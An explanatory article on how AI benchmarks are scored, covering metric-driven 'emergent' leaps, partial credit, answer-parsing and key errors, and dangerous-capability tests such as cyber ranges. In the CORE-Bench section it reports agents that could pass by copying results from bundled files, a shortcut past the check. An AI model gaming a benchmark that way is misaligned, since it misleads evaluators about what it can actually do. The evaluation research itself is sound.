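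Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Under exact match, accuracy on four- and five-digit answers jumped at the largest model sizes. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, the improvement became gradual. When they added enough test questions, even the small models scored above chance under exact match, so part of the apparent jump came from tests too short to detect rare successes.

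For models they couldn't run, they used published results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities there appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This percentage would mean more if we knew what share of all BIG-Bench results used those measures, since a popular measure will produce many of the leaps even if it is no more likely than others to produce them. Their rescoring is better evidence. They took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models seemed to leap in multiple-choice accuracy and rescored them using the probability the models gave to each option, and the leaps disappeared.

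Researchers could also create an apparent leap in ability on purpose by changing the scoring. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved gradually with size when each image was scored separately, but seemed to gain a new ability suddenly when they got credit only for classifying a whole sequence of images correctly.

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei defends the concept of emergent abilities, which he had helped define. He accepts that some leaps become smooth under another measure, but thinks people often care about exact match. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but he considers any partial credit for it arbitrary. Edit distance, for example, gives 37 and 98 the same score because each differs from 38 by one digit. His objection is weaker for a benchmark whose items have natural parts, such as four separate statements.

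Wei also points out that smooth improvement on some tasks doesn't prove that performance improves smoothly on all of them. He shows BIG-Bench results where several measures that give partial credit still rise sharply at the same model size. Schaeffer and colleagues say they aren't claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined models at different points in their training on two multiple-choice exams. Accuracy, the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) and the probability of the correct option all began to improve once the training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, fell below a certain level. The last two measures are continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring can't be the whole explanation for this threshold.

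*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) may contain the most direct test of the all-or-nothing explanation. It compares models trained on addition from different random starting points, and replaces exact match with the model's largest loss on any one token. This measure is continuous but, like exact match, penalizes an answer for a single bad token. The models still fell into two clusters, which suggests that some had learned to add longer numbers and others hadn't. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) likewise reports sharp gains in the probability of the correct token, during training and across model sizes.

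There are also doubts about the "emergence score" that Schaeffer and colleagues used in part of their analysis to screen BIG-Bench for leaps. The score divides the range of a model family's results by a typical step between neighbouring sizes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The range is 85 and the typical step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5, which is below the threshold for a leap despite the jump from 20% to 90%. The 92% figure doesn't depend on this score, because it comes from a list of leaps that Wei had compiled by hand.

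*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concluded that, as of November 2026, the choice of measure explained some reported jumps in performance but not all. It remains unclear which of the others reflect a real change in how the model works. For a multi-part benchmark, plotting part accuracy next to the all-correct rate is an easy first check. If part accuracy jumps too, the all-or-nothing rule didn't create the jump.

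Wei had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict exact-match results. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes some progress since then. In one 2025 project that compared 25 sets of training data, measures based on probabilities made results on five benchmarks more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the computing power. However, comparing sets of training data is easier than predicting when a new ability will appear. An evaluator with only saved text can't calculate those probabilities, so partial credit may be the closest available substitute.

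### Tests of dangerous abilities

On a test of dangerous abilities, a score that is too low can reassure people who ought to be worried. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts as right only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their specialities.

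The experts scored lower than the model's 43.8% under the same strict rule, so that figure alone doesn't show that the model is too unreliable to help anyone. Suppose for simplicity that every question had five statements and that errors were independent. The model would then have judged about 85% of statements correctly and the experts about 74%. The strict score doesn't show how much sound advice the failed answers contained. Proportional credit would count that advice, but it wouldn't show whether an answer included the one mistake that ruins an experiment, and it would give 50% to someone who flipped coins.

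UK AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. In one range, The Last Ones, the agent has to complete a chain of 32 steps to steal data from a protected company database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how these steps are grouped into nine milestones, which are used to measure progress. An agent that stops just before a milestone gets the same credit on that scale as one that stops just after the previous milestone.

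UK AISI has published both the average number of steps and the number of completed attacks. In April 2026, according to the news site The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. All-or-nothing scoring would give Opus 4.6 the same score as a model that never got past the first step. The average alone doesn't show whether a model ever completed the attack, since a model could average 22 steps without reaching the database.

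The two numbers for Mythos Preview are more informative together. If they cover the same ten attempts, the three complete attacks account for 96 of about 220 steps, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps, only slightly better than Opus 4.6's average. Bowley (2026) reports in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that Opus 4.6's attempts ranged from 11 to 22 steps, so its best attempt got further than Mythos Preview's typical failure. The most important difference was that Mythos Preview sometimes completed the attack.

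Partial credit is also hard to interpret when each step depends on the one before. An agent that gets stuck at step 18 earns nothing for steps 19 to 32, even if it could do most of them. If a human attacker could help it past step 18, the step count would underestimate the danger.

Bowley emphasises the 70% failure rate and estimates that a human expert would be cheaper and more reliable. But an attacker may need only one success. At 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or 97%. Failed attempts might alert the defenders, so the real chance would depend on the target.

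Later results show how quickly a strict score can change. UK AISI reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, though the rise could easily be chance. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a range no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

The institute's headline result for its hardest range, Zero Energy, is whether a model solved it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that those two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. That result doesn't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came, which someone watching for the next dangerous model would want to know. Step counts are harder to define here because the designers didn't plant a route into the network. A list of expected steps could give a low score to an agent that found a shortcut.

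*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra. Even 12 successes out of 12 are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%. This uncertainty makes little difference to how dangerous the model is, but it would matter to someone who needed the model to succeed every time.

### Right once or right every time

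Evaluators can also treat repeated attempts at a task as its parts, as *Bank-World* did for its banking tasks. They write *pass@k* for the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* for the chance that all of them do. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Its chance of succeeding three times in a row is 0.75<sup>3</sup>, or 42%, while its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is 98%. *Pass^k* suits an agent that serves customers, while *pass@k* suits a programmer who can test several patches and keep one that works.

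Google DeepMind applied this idea to easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark it released on 24 November 2026. The benchmark has 544 questions, grouped into 136 families of four closely related questions. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. The correct answer is a list of five colours, so even a single question can have several parts.

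The top five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. They scored 100% on families when one success was enough, but 80.5% to 92.4% when they had to succeed consistently. The weakest model scored about 99% by the lenient measure and 18.6% by the strict one.

The strict measure apparently requires more than four right answers per family. If it required only four, a model that gets 96% of its answers right could fail at most 16% of families (18%, allowing for rounding), but one of the top five failed 19.5%. Four attempts at each of the four questions would make 16 answers, which fits the aim of testing both repeated runs and related questions. If errors were independent, requiring 16 right answers would give these models family scores of only 52% to 72%. Their actual scores were much higher, so their mistakes must have fallen mostly in the same few families. Kelly and colleagues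 found that 73% of all wrong answers involved visual perception.

The 7.6% shortfall in GPT-6.2 Astra's first-place score applies to families of questions, not to single questions. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) confuses the two when it infers that the model still gets roughly one easy question in 13 wrong. By the figures for single answers, the top models get only about one in 25 to one in 50 wrong.

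Even that rate doesn't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it gives the exam far more troublesome questions than ordinary use would.

### Choosing a rule

People who build evaluations give different advice mostly because they want to learn different things. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend continuous or linear measures for predicting how models will improve, and large test sets for anyone who prefers a strict measure. Wei wants benchmarks to measure the behaviour that people care about, because researchers will optimise for whatever the benchmark rewards. Generous partial credit could encourage them to collect points for easy parts without ever finishing the task.

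Anthropic separates tests of new abilities, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression tests, which check that an agent can still do what it did before and should stay near 100%. Partial credit is most useful in tests of new abilities, where a strict score might stay at zero for months while the agent improves. In regression tests it adds little precision, and the developer may need to know about even a single failed part.

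Anthropic's advice to build in partial credit is in some tension with its advice to grade what an agent produced instead of the path it took, because identifying a problem and verifying a customer are steps along that path. A harness can follow both pieces of advice by rewarding only steps that any acceptable solution must include. Checking a customer's identity before a refund probably qualifies, but opening a particular file before editing a program may not.

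The most practical compromise is to make the essential parts mandatory and give partial credit for the rest. Anthropic's sample refund task has nine checks: three on the quality of the conversation, two on the final records, three on the agent's actions and one that limits it to ten turns. If the checks have equal weight and the pass mark is 80%, an agent that never verifies the customer's identity can still pass with 89%. But if every check is mandatory, an agent that does everything else properly but takes 11 turns fails. A better rule would make only the identity check and the refund mandatory.

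Evaluators can also report both the all-correct rate and the mean partial score, which takes almost no extra work because both come from the same verdicts. They should decide which one is the main result before they run the models, because otherwise a developer can choose whichever looks better. For a test of dangerous abilities, the developer may be tempted to choose the lower score.

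## Errors in reading and splitting the answer

A harness with a sensible scoring rule can still give the wrong score if it extracts the wrong text or splits it in the wrong places. These errors can be larger than the score differences between models, and they lower some models' scores much more than others' because models format their answers differently.

### How the harness finds an answer

Suppose a question asks how many bread rolls a baker has left, and the model replies, "She fills 6 boxes with 12 rolls each, so 6 × 12 = 72. She gives away 10, which leaves 62 rolls, or just over 5 dozen." The correct answer is 62, but a harness that looks for an agreed marker, such as four hash signs before the final number, will mark this reply wrong because it has no marker. A harness that takes the number after an equals sign will also mark it wrong because it reads 72, as will one that takes the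 last number, which is 5.

Many harnesses try several patterns in turn. *ABCD* (2026) describes the sequence for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options. The code first looks for "answer is" followed by a letter. If the earlier attempts fail, it accepts the last capital letter from A to J that stands alone, so it would record a reply that ends "I can't tell" as option I. Such fallbacks may seldom matter, since the first pattern matched more than 95% of replies for most models when *ABCD* used a similar sequence.

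A harness can allow variation in how an answer is written and still restrict which answers it accepts. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) compares a strict parser, which accepts only an exact form such as "Answer: A", with a more robust one that allows small variations in the marker. Both require the answer to be one of the options shown or "ABSTAIN". The main results use the robust parser because the strict one rejected some clear answers over minor formatting differences.

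The prompt can also ask for structured output, usually in JSON, a standard text format that labels every value. This suits multi-part answers because the harness can look up part (c) by name. But one missing bracket can make the whole reply unreadable. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), which tests whether models can review mathematical code, rejects malformed JSON without trying to repair it. This policy treats every model alike, but in a ten-part answer, one punctuation mistake would lose all ten parts.

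Another language model can extract the answers instead. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), a Qwen model extracts values of a specified kind from each reply and returns them as JSON. Human annotators checked a sample of its work. The model made some mistakes, so the study corrected its final estimates with a statistical method that combines human and automatic labels. This method removes bias from an average but doesn't correct individual verdicts.

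### When the parts don't line up

Suppose a right-angled triangle has shorter sides of 3 and 4, and a question asks for its hypotenuse, area, perimeter and the radius of its inscribed circle. The model skips the area, gets the other three right and writes "5, 12, 1". A harness that splits at the commas and compares by position reads the answer like this:

| Part | Key | What the model meant | What the harness reads | Verdict |
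|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotenuse | 5 | 5 | 5 | Right |
| Area | 6 | Skipped | 12 | Wrong |
| Perimeter | 12 | 12 | 1 | Wrong |
| Radius | 1 | 1 | Nothing | Missing |

The number of correct parts falls from three to one, so the score under proportional credit falls from 0.75 to 0.25. The all-or-nothing score is 0 either way. An extra piece at the beginning lowers the score more. If the model repeats the two sides from the question before giving a perfect answer, it writes "3, 4, 5, 6, 12, 1". None of the first four numbers matches the correct number for its position, so the answer scores 0 under both rules.

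If a model skips part *j* of *k* and gets the rest right, a grader that matches answers to parts by position credits only the *j* − 1 parts before the skipped one, unless a later answer happens to match the key for the part before it. If every part is equally likely to be skipped, an average of (*k* − 1)/2 correct parts go uncredited, or 4.5 for a ten-part item.

Chance matches are common with true/false statements. If the key is all true, as in the biology question about nail-patella syndrome, a skipped statement does no further harm, because the remaining answers match wherever they land. The harness could also try to repair a shifted answer by finding the arrangement that best fits the key, but this can give undeserved credit. Suppose the key is true, false, true, false and the model writes only "true, true, false". It got three right if it skipped the second statement but only one if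 it stopped after the third, and the answer doesn't show which happened.

Longer parts make this kind of repair much safer. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, had models copy a meaningless text while replacing certain words according to a list of rules. His earlier study had compared each line of the answer with the line of the same number in the key. If a model copied lines 1 to 4 of a seven-line text, repeated lines 2 to 4 and then finished correctly, that method compared the repeated lines with lines 5 to 7 of the key and never checked the model's actual copies of lines 5 to 7. In 62% of GPT-4o mini's answers, at least one line changed length, went missing or appeared in the wrong place.

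Kutomanov now uses sequence alignment, which biologists use to compare genes. The code first pairs lines that match exactly, ignoring whether the model made the required replacements. It then pairs the remaining lines if more than half of the words in the shorter line match, and counts the rest as omissions or insertions. In the 38% of answers with no structural problems, the old and new methods gave the same result for every word.

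The realignment showed that at most 16% of the failures in the earlier study were wrong replacements in the right place. Some of the others were real errors too, since GPT-4o mini left out about a sixth of the words it should have copied. But the old score made a model that had lost its place look unable to follow the rules. Kutomanov reports the two problems separately, which seems the fairest way to treat a skipped part in other benchmarks too.

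For short answers, labeling the parts is better than guessing how to split them. *MathCanvas* (2025), a study of mathematical problems that call for diagrams, puts numbered tags around each part of the key. A language model then fills in the same tags from the solution, so a missing part doesn't shift the ones after it. However, the model is given the key along with the solution, so when a confused solution contains several candidate values, it may pick the one that matches.

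### Separators, order and repeats

A separator is unreliable if it can also occur inside a part. Splitting at commas turns the two intervals "(−3, 5), (7, 9)" into four meaningless fragments, and "1,200, 45" into three numbers instead of two. Decimal points can cause similar errors. For example, the scorer for LegalBench's tax task deleted them. When *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* rescored the same responses to the 96 test cases with a corrected scorer, the share accepted rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

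Some harnesses compare the parts of an answer by position even when their order doesn't matter. If a question asks for all the solutions of an equation, "−3 and 2" is as good as "2 and −3", but a comparison by position marks both numbers wrong. When a complete answer lists *k* different parts in random order, on average one of them lands in its expected place, whatever *k* is. A perfect answer with four solutions would therefore earn an average of 0.25 under proportional credit. Order does matter in some answers, such as coordinates, where (2, −3) and (−3, 2) are different points, so the key has to specify whether it matters.

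Repeated entries can produce false passes. In TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, one task requires password records for several users. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* reports that the evaluator counts valid records without checking whether they belong to different users, so a file that repeats one record passes. The same error can occur on a question with several correct options if the harness counts list entries. If A is one of four correct options, the answer "A, A, A, A" would get full marks for recall. Removing duplicates before counting fixes this, though repeated words in a Connections grouping need a more careful policy.

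Two different answers to the same part are harder to handle. If a JSON reply gives "true" for part (b) and later "false" for part (b), many standard JSON readers silently keep the last value. *LeanReviewBench* rejects such replies. Keeping the last value is defensible if the model was correcting itself, but harness developers should choose and document this behavior rather than rely on a software library's default.

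A parser can also leave extra text in an answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested whether a misleading hint would lower accuracy. In the original scoring, 154 of 400 answers were marked correct without the hint and none of 400 with it, an apparent effect of 38.5 percentage points. But every answer marked wrong contained the correct answer followed by a source marker, which the models had been told to include and the parser failed to remove. Once the code deleted the marker, all 800 answers were marked correct, which showed that the hint had changed only how often the models cited their source.

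### The same answers under different readers

The cleanest way to measure the effect of the reading step is to save a model's answers and change only the code that reads them. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, did this with Qwen3-8B's answers to the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems:

| Reading rule | Answers marked correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
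| Last number in the reply | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after the four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Phrases and equals signs, then last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The hash rule missed some answers because the model kept writing after the marker or put its final value elsewhere. The third rule looked for "answer is", "final answer" or an equals sign in a particular position, and it often picked up an intermediate calculation. It used the last number only if it found none of these, so it could do worse than the last-number rule only when one of its patterns picked out the wrong number. This must have happened in at least 472 answers, more than a third of the total.

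Verma doesn't conclude that the last-number rule is correct. The rule could also mark some answers correct by accident, and the comparison has no human labels to show how often. A rule's name isn't enough to identify it. In another of Verma's experiments with the same model, questions and length limit, "strict" accuracy was 92.04%, higher than all three figures here.

A similar marker rule lowered a smaller model's score far more. EleutherAI's evaluation library reads each GSM8K output in two ways, one flexible and one strict. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.566 under the flexible method and 0.232 under the strict one. The model often put a dollar sign between the hash signs and the number, which the strict pattern did not allow. The strict pattern rejected 617 of 1,000 replies, and another extractor marked 336 of those correct, which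 accounts for essentially the whole difference between the two scores.

Singh was studying compressed models, which store their numbers less precisely to save memory. On 200 of the questions, switching from the flexible reader to the strict one changed the verdict on 45.5% of answers, always from right to wrong. Replacing the model with a compressed version changed 28.7% of verdicts on average, in either direction. A developer who used different readers for the original and compressed models could easily mistake the reader's effect for damage from compression.

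Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, describes a fault that affected a comparison of agent frameworks. The questions had two options, A and B, but when the code found no answer in the expected form, it accepted any standalone capital letter, so it read replies that began "I can determine that..." as option I. Replies produced with OpenAI's framework averaged 765 characters, while those produced with another framework, CrewAI, were typically a single letter. The fault caused errors of 32 to 41 percentage points, enough to distort the ranking of the frameworks. CrewAI's apparent lead over OpenAI's framework fell from 48 points to 15 when Gringras changed the code to accept only the letters A to E.

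Even the corrected pattern could mistake the article "A" at the start of a sentence for an option. The original fault didn't affect the study's main results, because the main code checked each letter against the available options. The main code also took the last valid answer marker instead of the first. Using the last marker made little difference to most models, but it raised Llama 4's accuracy on a test of social bias from 76.7% to 93.0%, because that model tended to discuss possible answers before choosing one.

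Reading errors can change model rankings because some models lose far more points to them than others. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, pattern matching failed to find an answer in 94.1% of replies from the smallest EuroLLM model and 1.2% of those from the next size up. Some of the unreadable replies may have contained no answer, but with so many failures, the smallest model's score is a very poor measure of its knowledge.

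Errors in reading answers can also reverse the ranking of two models. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), Gemma-3-27B ranked above Qwen-3-32B on MMLU when answers were graded by pattern matching, but below it when they were graded by human markers or a language-model judge.

Experiments that change the length of replies are especially vulnerable to errors in reading the answer. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) studied what happens when models read or write compressed language. In one comparison, the harness could read 49.2% of Gemma-4-E4B's original answers and about 88% of its shorter ones, so compression seemed to make the model more accurate. *CAVEWOMAN* doesn't count such gains as real unless the harness could read at least 95% of the original answers. Other evaluators could use a similar threshold, provided they report how many comparisons it excludes.

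### DROP on the Open LLM Leaderboard

In 2023, errors in reading models' answers made the DROP benchmark unusable on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a major public ranking. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had added DROP to the leaderboard that autumn. DROP asks questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic based on a passage. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, including some that did well on the other benchmarks.

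The harness gave partial credit using F1, which compared the words in the reply with the words in the key. The prompt contained worked examples, and many models answered the question correctly and then invented another passage. In Hugging Face's discussion thread *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update* (2023), a user pointed out that Mistral 7B had answered the first question correctly with "10" and then started a new passage about a basketball team.

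Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*, a blog post about the DROP scores, traces a similar reply through the code. The reply was "10", two line breaks, and then a new passage about a census with a population of 1,001,360. The key was 10. The harness normalised both texts, or rewrote them in a standard form, before comparing them. It split the text at spaces and hyphens but not at line breaks, so it treated "10", the line breaks and the word "Passage" as a single piece, which it couldn't convert to a number. It converted the 10 in the key to 10.0. The normalised reply contained "10" but not "10.0", so it had nothing in common with the key and scored 0.

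Fixing the number format alone would not have rescued this answer. With one match among seven items, precision would be 1/7 and recall 1, so F1 would be

2 × 1 / (7 + 1) = 0.25

The other six items came from the invented passage. The harness used the full stop as a stop character, so a model that gave its answer without one kept going until the end of the first sentence of the next passage. The same setting cut off decimals, so an answer of 12.25 became 12. A closer look at five models found that none got a single decimal answer right.

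Hugging Face tried cutting the saved replies at the first line break instead. The new scores agreed much better with the models' results on other benchmarks. But rescoring couldn't recover the decimals, because generation had stopped before the digits after the point. Hugging Face estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples and removed DROP from the leaderboard instead. These errors occurred even though EleutherAI's harness had followed DROP's official scoring code closely.

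Like DROP, the leaderboard's version of GSM8K had an unsuitable stop character. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, generation stopped at a colon, which unfairly lowered the scores of many models that wrote longer explanations.

### Rescoring mathematics with Math-Verify

The leaderboard's second version had a similar problem with mathematics. It used 1,324 of the hardest problems from a dataset called MATH, and five examples in the prompt showed models how to end their replies, with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Many models put the answer in a box instead. In a post on the leaderboard's forum, *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, SandInTheDunes pointed out a large gap between the mathematics scores of that model and its base model. The leaderboard's staff replied that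 models trained to follow instructions often didn't keep to the format in the examples.

In February 2025, Hugging Face replaced the old scorer with its own program, Math-Verify, and re-evaluated all 3,751 submitted models. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that models received credit for 61 more problems on average, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. The gains were very uneven, with scores more than doubling for Qwen models and almost tripling for DeepSeek models. Nvidia's AceMath models took the top places in mathematics, with Qwen derivatives close behind. In the overall ranking, which also included other benchmarks, the first four places stayed the same, but many models rose by 200 places or more.

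Scoring errors seem to have affected answers with several components most. The old scorer couldn't read matrices or a union of two intervals. The largest average gains were in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), where, according to Hugging Face, many answers are matrices or sets of several solutions. Math-Verify also recognises equivalent answers that the old scorer treated as different, such as 1/3 and 0.333333, so the published totals combine gains from better reading and better comparison.

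Whether the old scores were unfair depends on what the benchmark was meant to measure. A model that did not use the required ending after five examples of it failed to follow the format, which matters if another program has to read its output. But the leaderboard presented the result as a mathematics score. *EuroLLM-22B* argues that minor formatting differences should count only in tests of formatting, such as parts of IFEval. A harness can measure both skills by accepting any clear answer for the main score and separately reporting how often the model used the requested format.

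## Errors in comparing each part with the answer key

After the harness finds the answer and splits it correctly, it must still check whether each part agrees with the key. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a small error in checking one part can change the score for the whole answer.

### How strict scoring magnifies small errors

Suppose a perfect model answers an item with *k* parts, and the harness wrongly rejects each correct part with probability *f*, the false-fail rate. If the errors are independent, the model's expected score under all-or-nothing scoring is

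(1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>

while under proportional credit it is 1 − *f*, however many parts there are.

| False-fail rate | Proportional credit | All-or-nothing, 4 parts | All-or-nothing, 10 parts | All-or-nothing, 50 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 78% |
| 1% | 99% | 96% | 90% | 61% |
| 2% | 98% | 92% | 82% | 36% |
| 5% | 95% | 81% | 60% | 8% |

Fifty parts may sound like a lot, but it is a realistic number when the parts are software tests.

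If a model gets 35% of the ten-part items completely right, a false-fail rate of 2% per part lowers its score to about 29%, a loss of six points compared with 18 for the perfect model. The loss therefore grows as models improve, which makes the gaps between them look smaller.

All-or-nothing scoring gives much better protection against false passes. An answer with two wrong parts gets full marks only if the harness misses both mistakes. If it has an independent 2% chance of missing each one, that happens in about 1 in 2,500 such answers. The protection fails if the key leaves out a requirement, because the harness then misses every failure to meet it.

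Most comparison errors come from a fault in a particular key, so they recur every time a model gives the correct answer. They are rarely as random as the calculation above assumes. If 2% of the parts in a benchmark have faulty keys, and these are scattered at random over ten-part items, the harness will reject a perfect answer to about 18% of the items on every run, so repeating the test doesn't help.

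### CORE-Bench

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can rerun the code behind a scientific paper and get the same results. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built it from 90 papers, with one to eight questions about each and 181 in total. A question might ask for a neural network's accuracy after a certain amount of training, or for a correlation shown in a plot. An agent solves a task only if it answers every question about the paper correctly. Siegel and colleagues chose this rule, and gave each task at least one question that is hard to guess, to prevent agents from solving tasks by guessing.

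To allow for results that vary between runs, they ran each paper's code three times and calculated a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. By the standard formula, the interval for three runs is

mean ± 4.30 × *s* × √(1 + 1/3)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the three results. This comes to about five standard deviations on either side. If the runs give 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93, the harness accepts anything from 0.87 to 0.97. But if all three give 0.92, the standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. The rule is generous to questions with noisy answers and allows no deviation at all on the rest.

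Siegel and colleagues left out papers with unstable results, such as one whose code gave a probability of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second. Only 17 of the 181 remaining questions had answers that varied. But even a fixed calculation can produce tiny differences, because computers store most decimals approximately. Many programming languages give 0.30000000000000004 for 0.1 + 0.2, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. An agent that reported 0.9200000000000002 instead of 0.92 would fail the question and therefore the whole task.

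Nobody paid much attention to this while agents were weak. The best agent in the original study solved 21% of the tasks at the hardest level, CORE-Bench Hard. In late 2025, the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with a different scaffold and found several grading errors. Kapoor announced the results on 3 December in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

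The change of scaffold had a large effect before anyone corrected the grading. The benchmark's creators had been using a scaffold of their own, CORE-Agent, and Carlini used Anthropic's Claude Code. All the scores below come from the original automatic grading:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
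| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Kapoor's team didn't know why Opus 4.5 gained so much. They suggested that the newer models might be better tuned to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions might limit a more capable model.

The team then manually checked Opus 4.5's answers from the Claude Code run. They marked its answers correct on eight tasks that had been misgraded, some because of the intervals and others because the questions had more than one reasonable interpretation. They also removed a task that had become impossible because the paper's code downloaded data from a web address that no longer worked. These changes raised the score from 78% to 95%.

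On the official *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, the percentages correspond to 19 of 45 tasks with CORE-Agent, 35 of 45 with Claude Code, and 42 of 44 after the corrections. Adding the eight corrected tasks to the 35 successes would give 43, one more than the final count. Either the original grading had already passed one of the eight, or it had passed the task that the team later removed.

Only the first 36 points of the rise from 42% to 95% came from the scaffold, and the other 18 came from corrected grading. Even the 36 points may not accurately measure the scaffold's effect, because the team corrected only the Claude Code run. The CORE-Agent run may also have contained correct answers that the harness rejected. The 95% isn't comparable with the other scores in the table either, because those weren't corrected.

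Grading errors like these are easy to miss while models solve few tasks, because a harness can wrongly reject only correct answers. Suppose faulty keys cause the harness to reject correct answers on eight of the 45 tasks. A model that can solve a fifth of the tasks would lose one or two successes, or about four percentage points, while a model that can solve all of them would lose 18 points.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, describe the revised grading rules. The new script allows for tiny numerical differences at the ends of each interval, using the default tolerance of a standard function, np.isclose. It also accepts an unrounded result when the key is rounded. If the key is 0.92, from three identical runs, the two versions treat answers like this:

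| Agent's answer | Original rule | Revised rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | Right | Right |
| 0.9200000000000002 | Wrong | Right |
| 0.9187 | Wrong | Right, if the key is a rounded value |
| 0.93 | Wrong | Wrong |

The rounding rule is necessary because the numerical tolerance is very small. By default, np.isclose accepts a difference of up to 0.00000001 plus a hundred-thousandth of the reference value, which is about 0.000009 for a key of 0.92. This default can be too generous when the answer is tiny. If the key were a probability of 0.000000003, an answer of 0 would pass, as would an answer four times the key.

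A third change fixed a type mismatch in one task, where the answer key was the string "True" and the agent had returned the Boolean value true. For some other tasks, the script now accepts more than one answer.

Nadgir and colleagues found faults that could make scores too low or too high. Fifteen tasks had errors such as wrong keys or badly worded questions. In another 20, an agent could take a shortcut, such as copying the result from a file that came with the paper. The harness would correctly match the copied number to the key, even though the agent hadn't reproduced anything.

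Scores stayed high after they fixed these problems and added ten new tasks. The best of 20 agents solved all 39 tasks in the new version, and five others solved 38. Opus 4.5 solved 35 with Claude Code and 32 with CORE-Agent, a gap of eight percentage points. It's hard to say how much of the earlier 36-point gap the corrections removed, because the tasks and settings had changed too. The scaffold still mattered a great deal for GPT-5.4, which scored 51% with CORE-Agent and 95% with OpenAI's own scaffold at the same effort setting.

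### Test suites as answer keys

On SWE-bench and its successors, each test that a patch has to pass is one part of the answer key. The developers who fixed the problem wrote new tests to check their own fix, so a test may depend on details that another good fix would handle differently. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The task was to make its diagrams show the types that programmers had declared. The developers' fix added a function called get_annotation, which the test file imports by name but the task description never mentions. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails when the test file loads, before any tests run.

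Proportional credit would barely raise such a patch's score, because a single wrong assumption in the test file makes every test in it fail. The tests fail together, so the false-fail rate is the same for one test as for the whole file.

Tests can also cover work that the task description leaves out. Another task came from a change that fixed three faults in a function of the mathematics library SymPy. The description covers only one of the faults, but the tests check all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described fault and failed the tests for the others.

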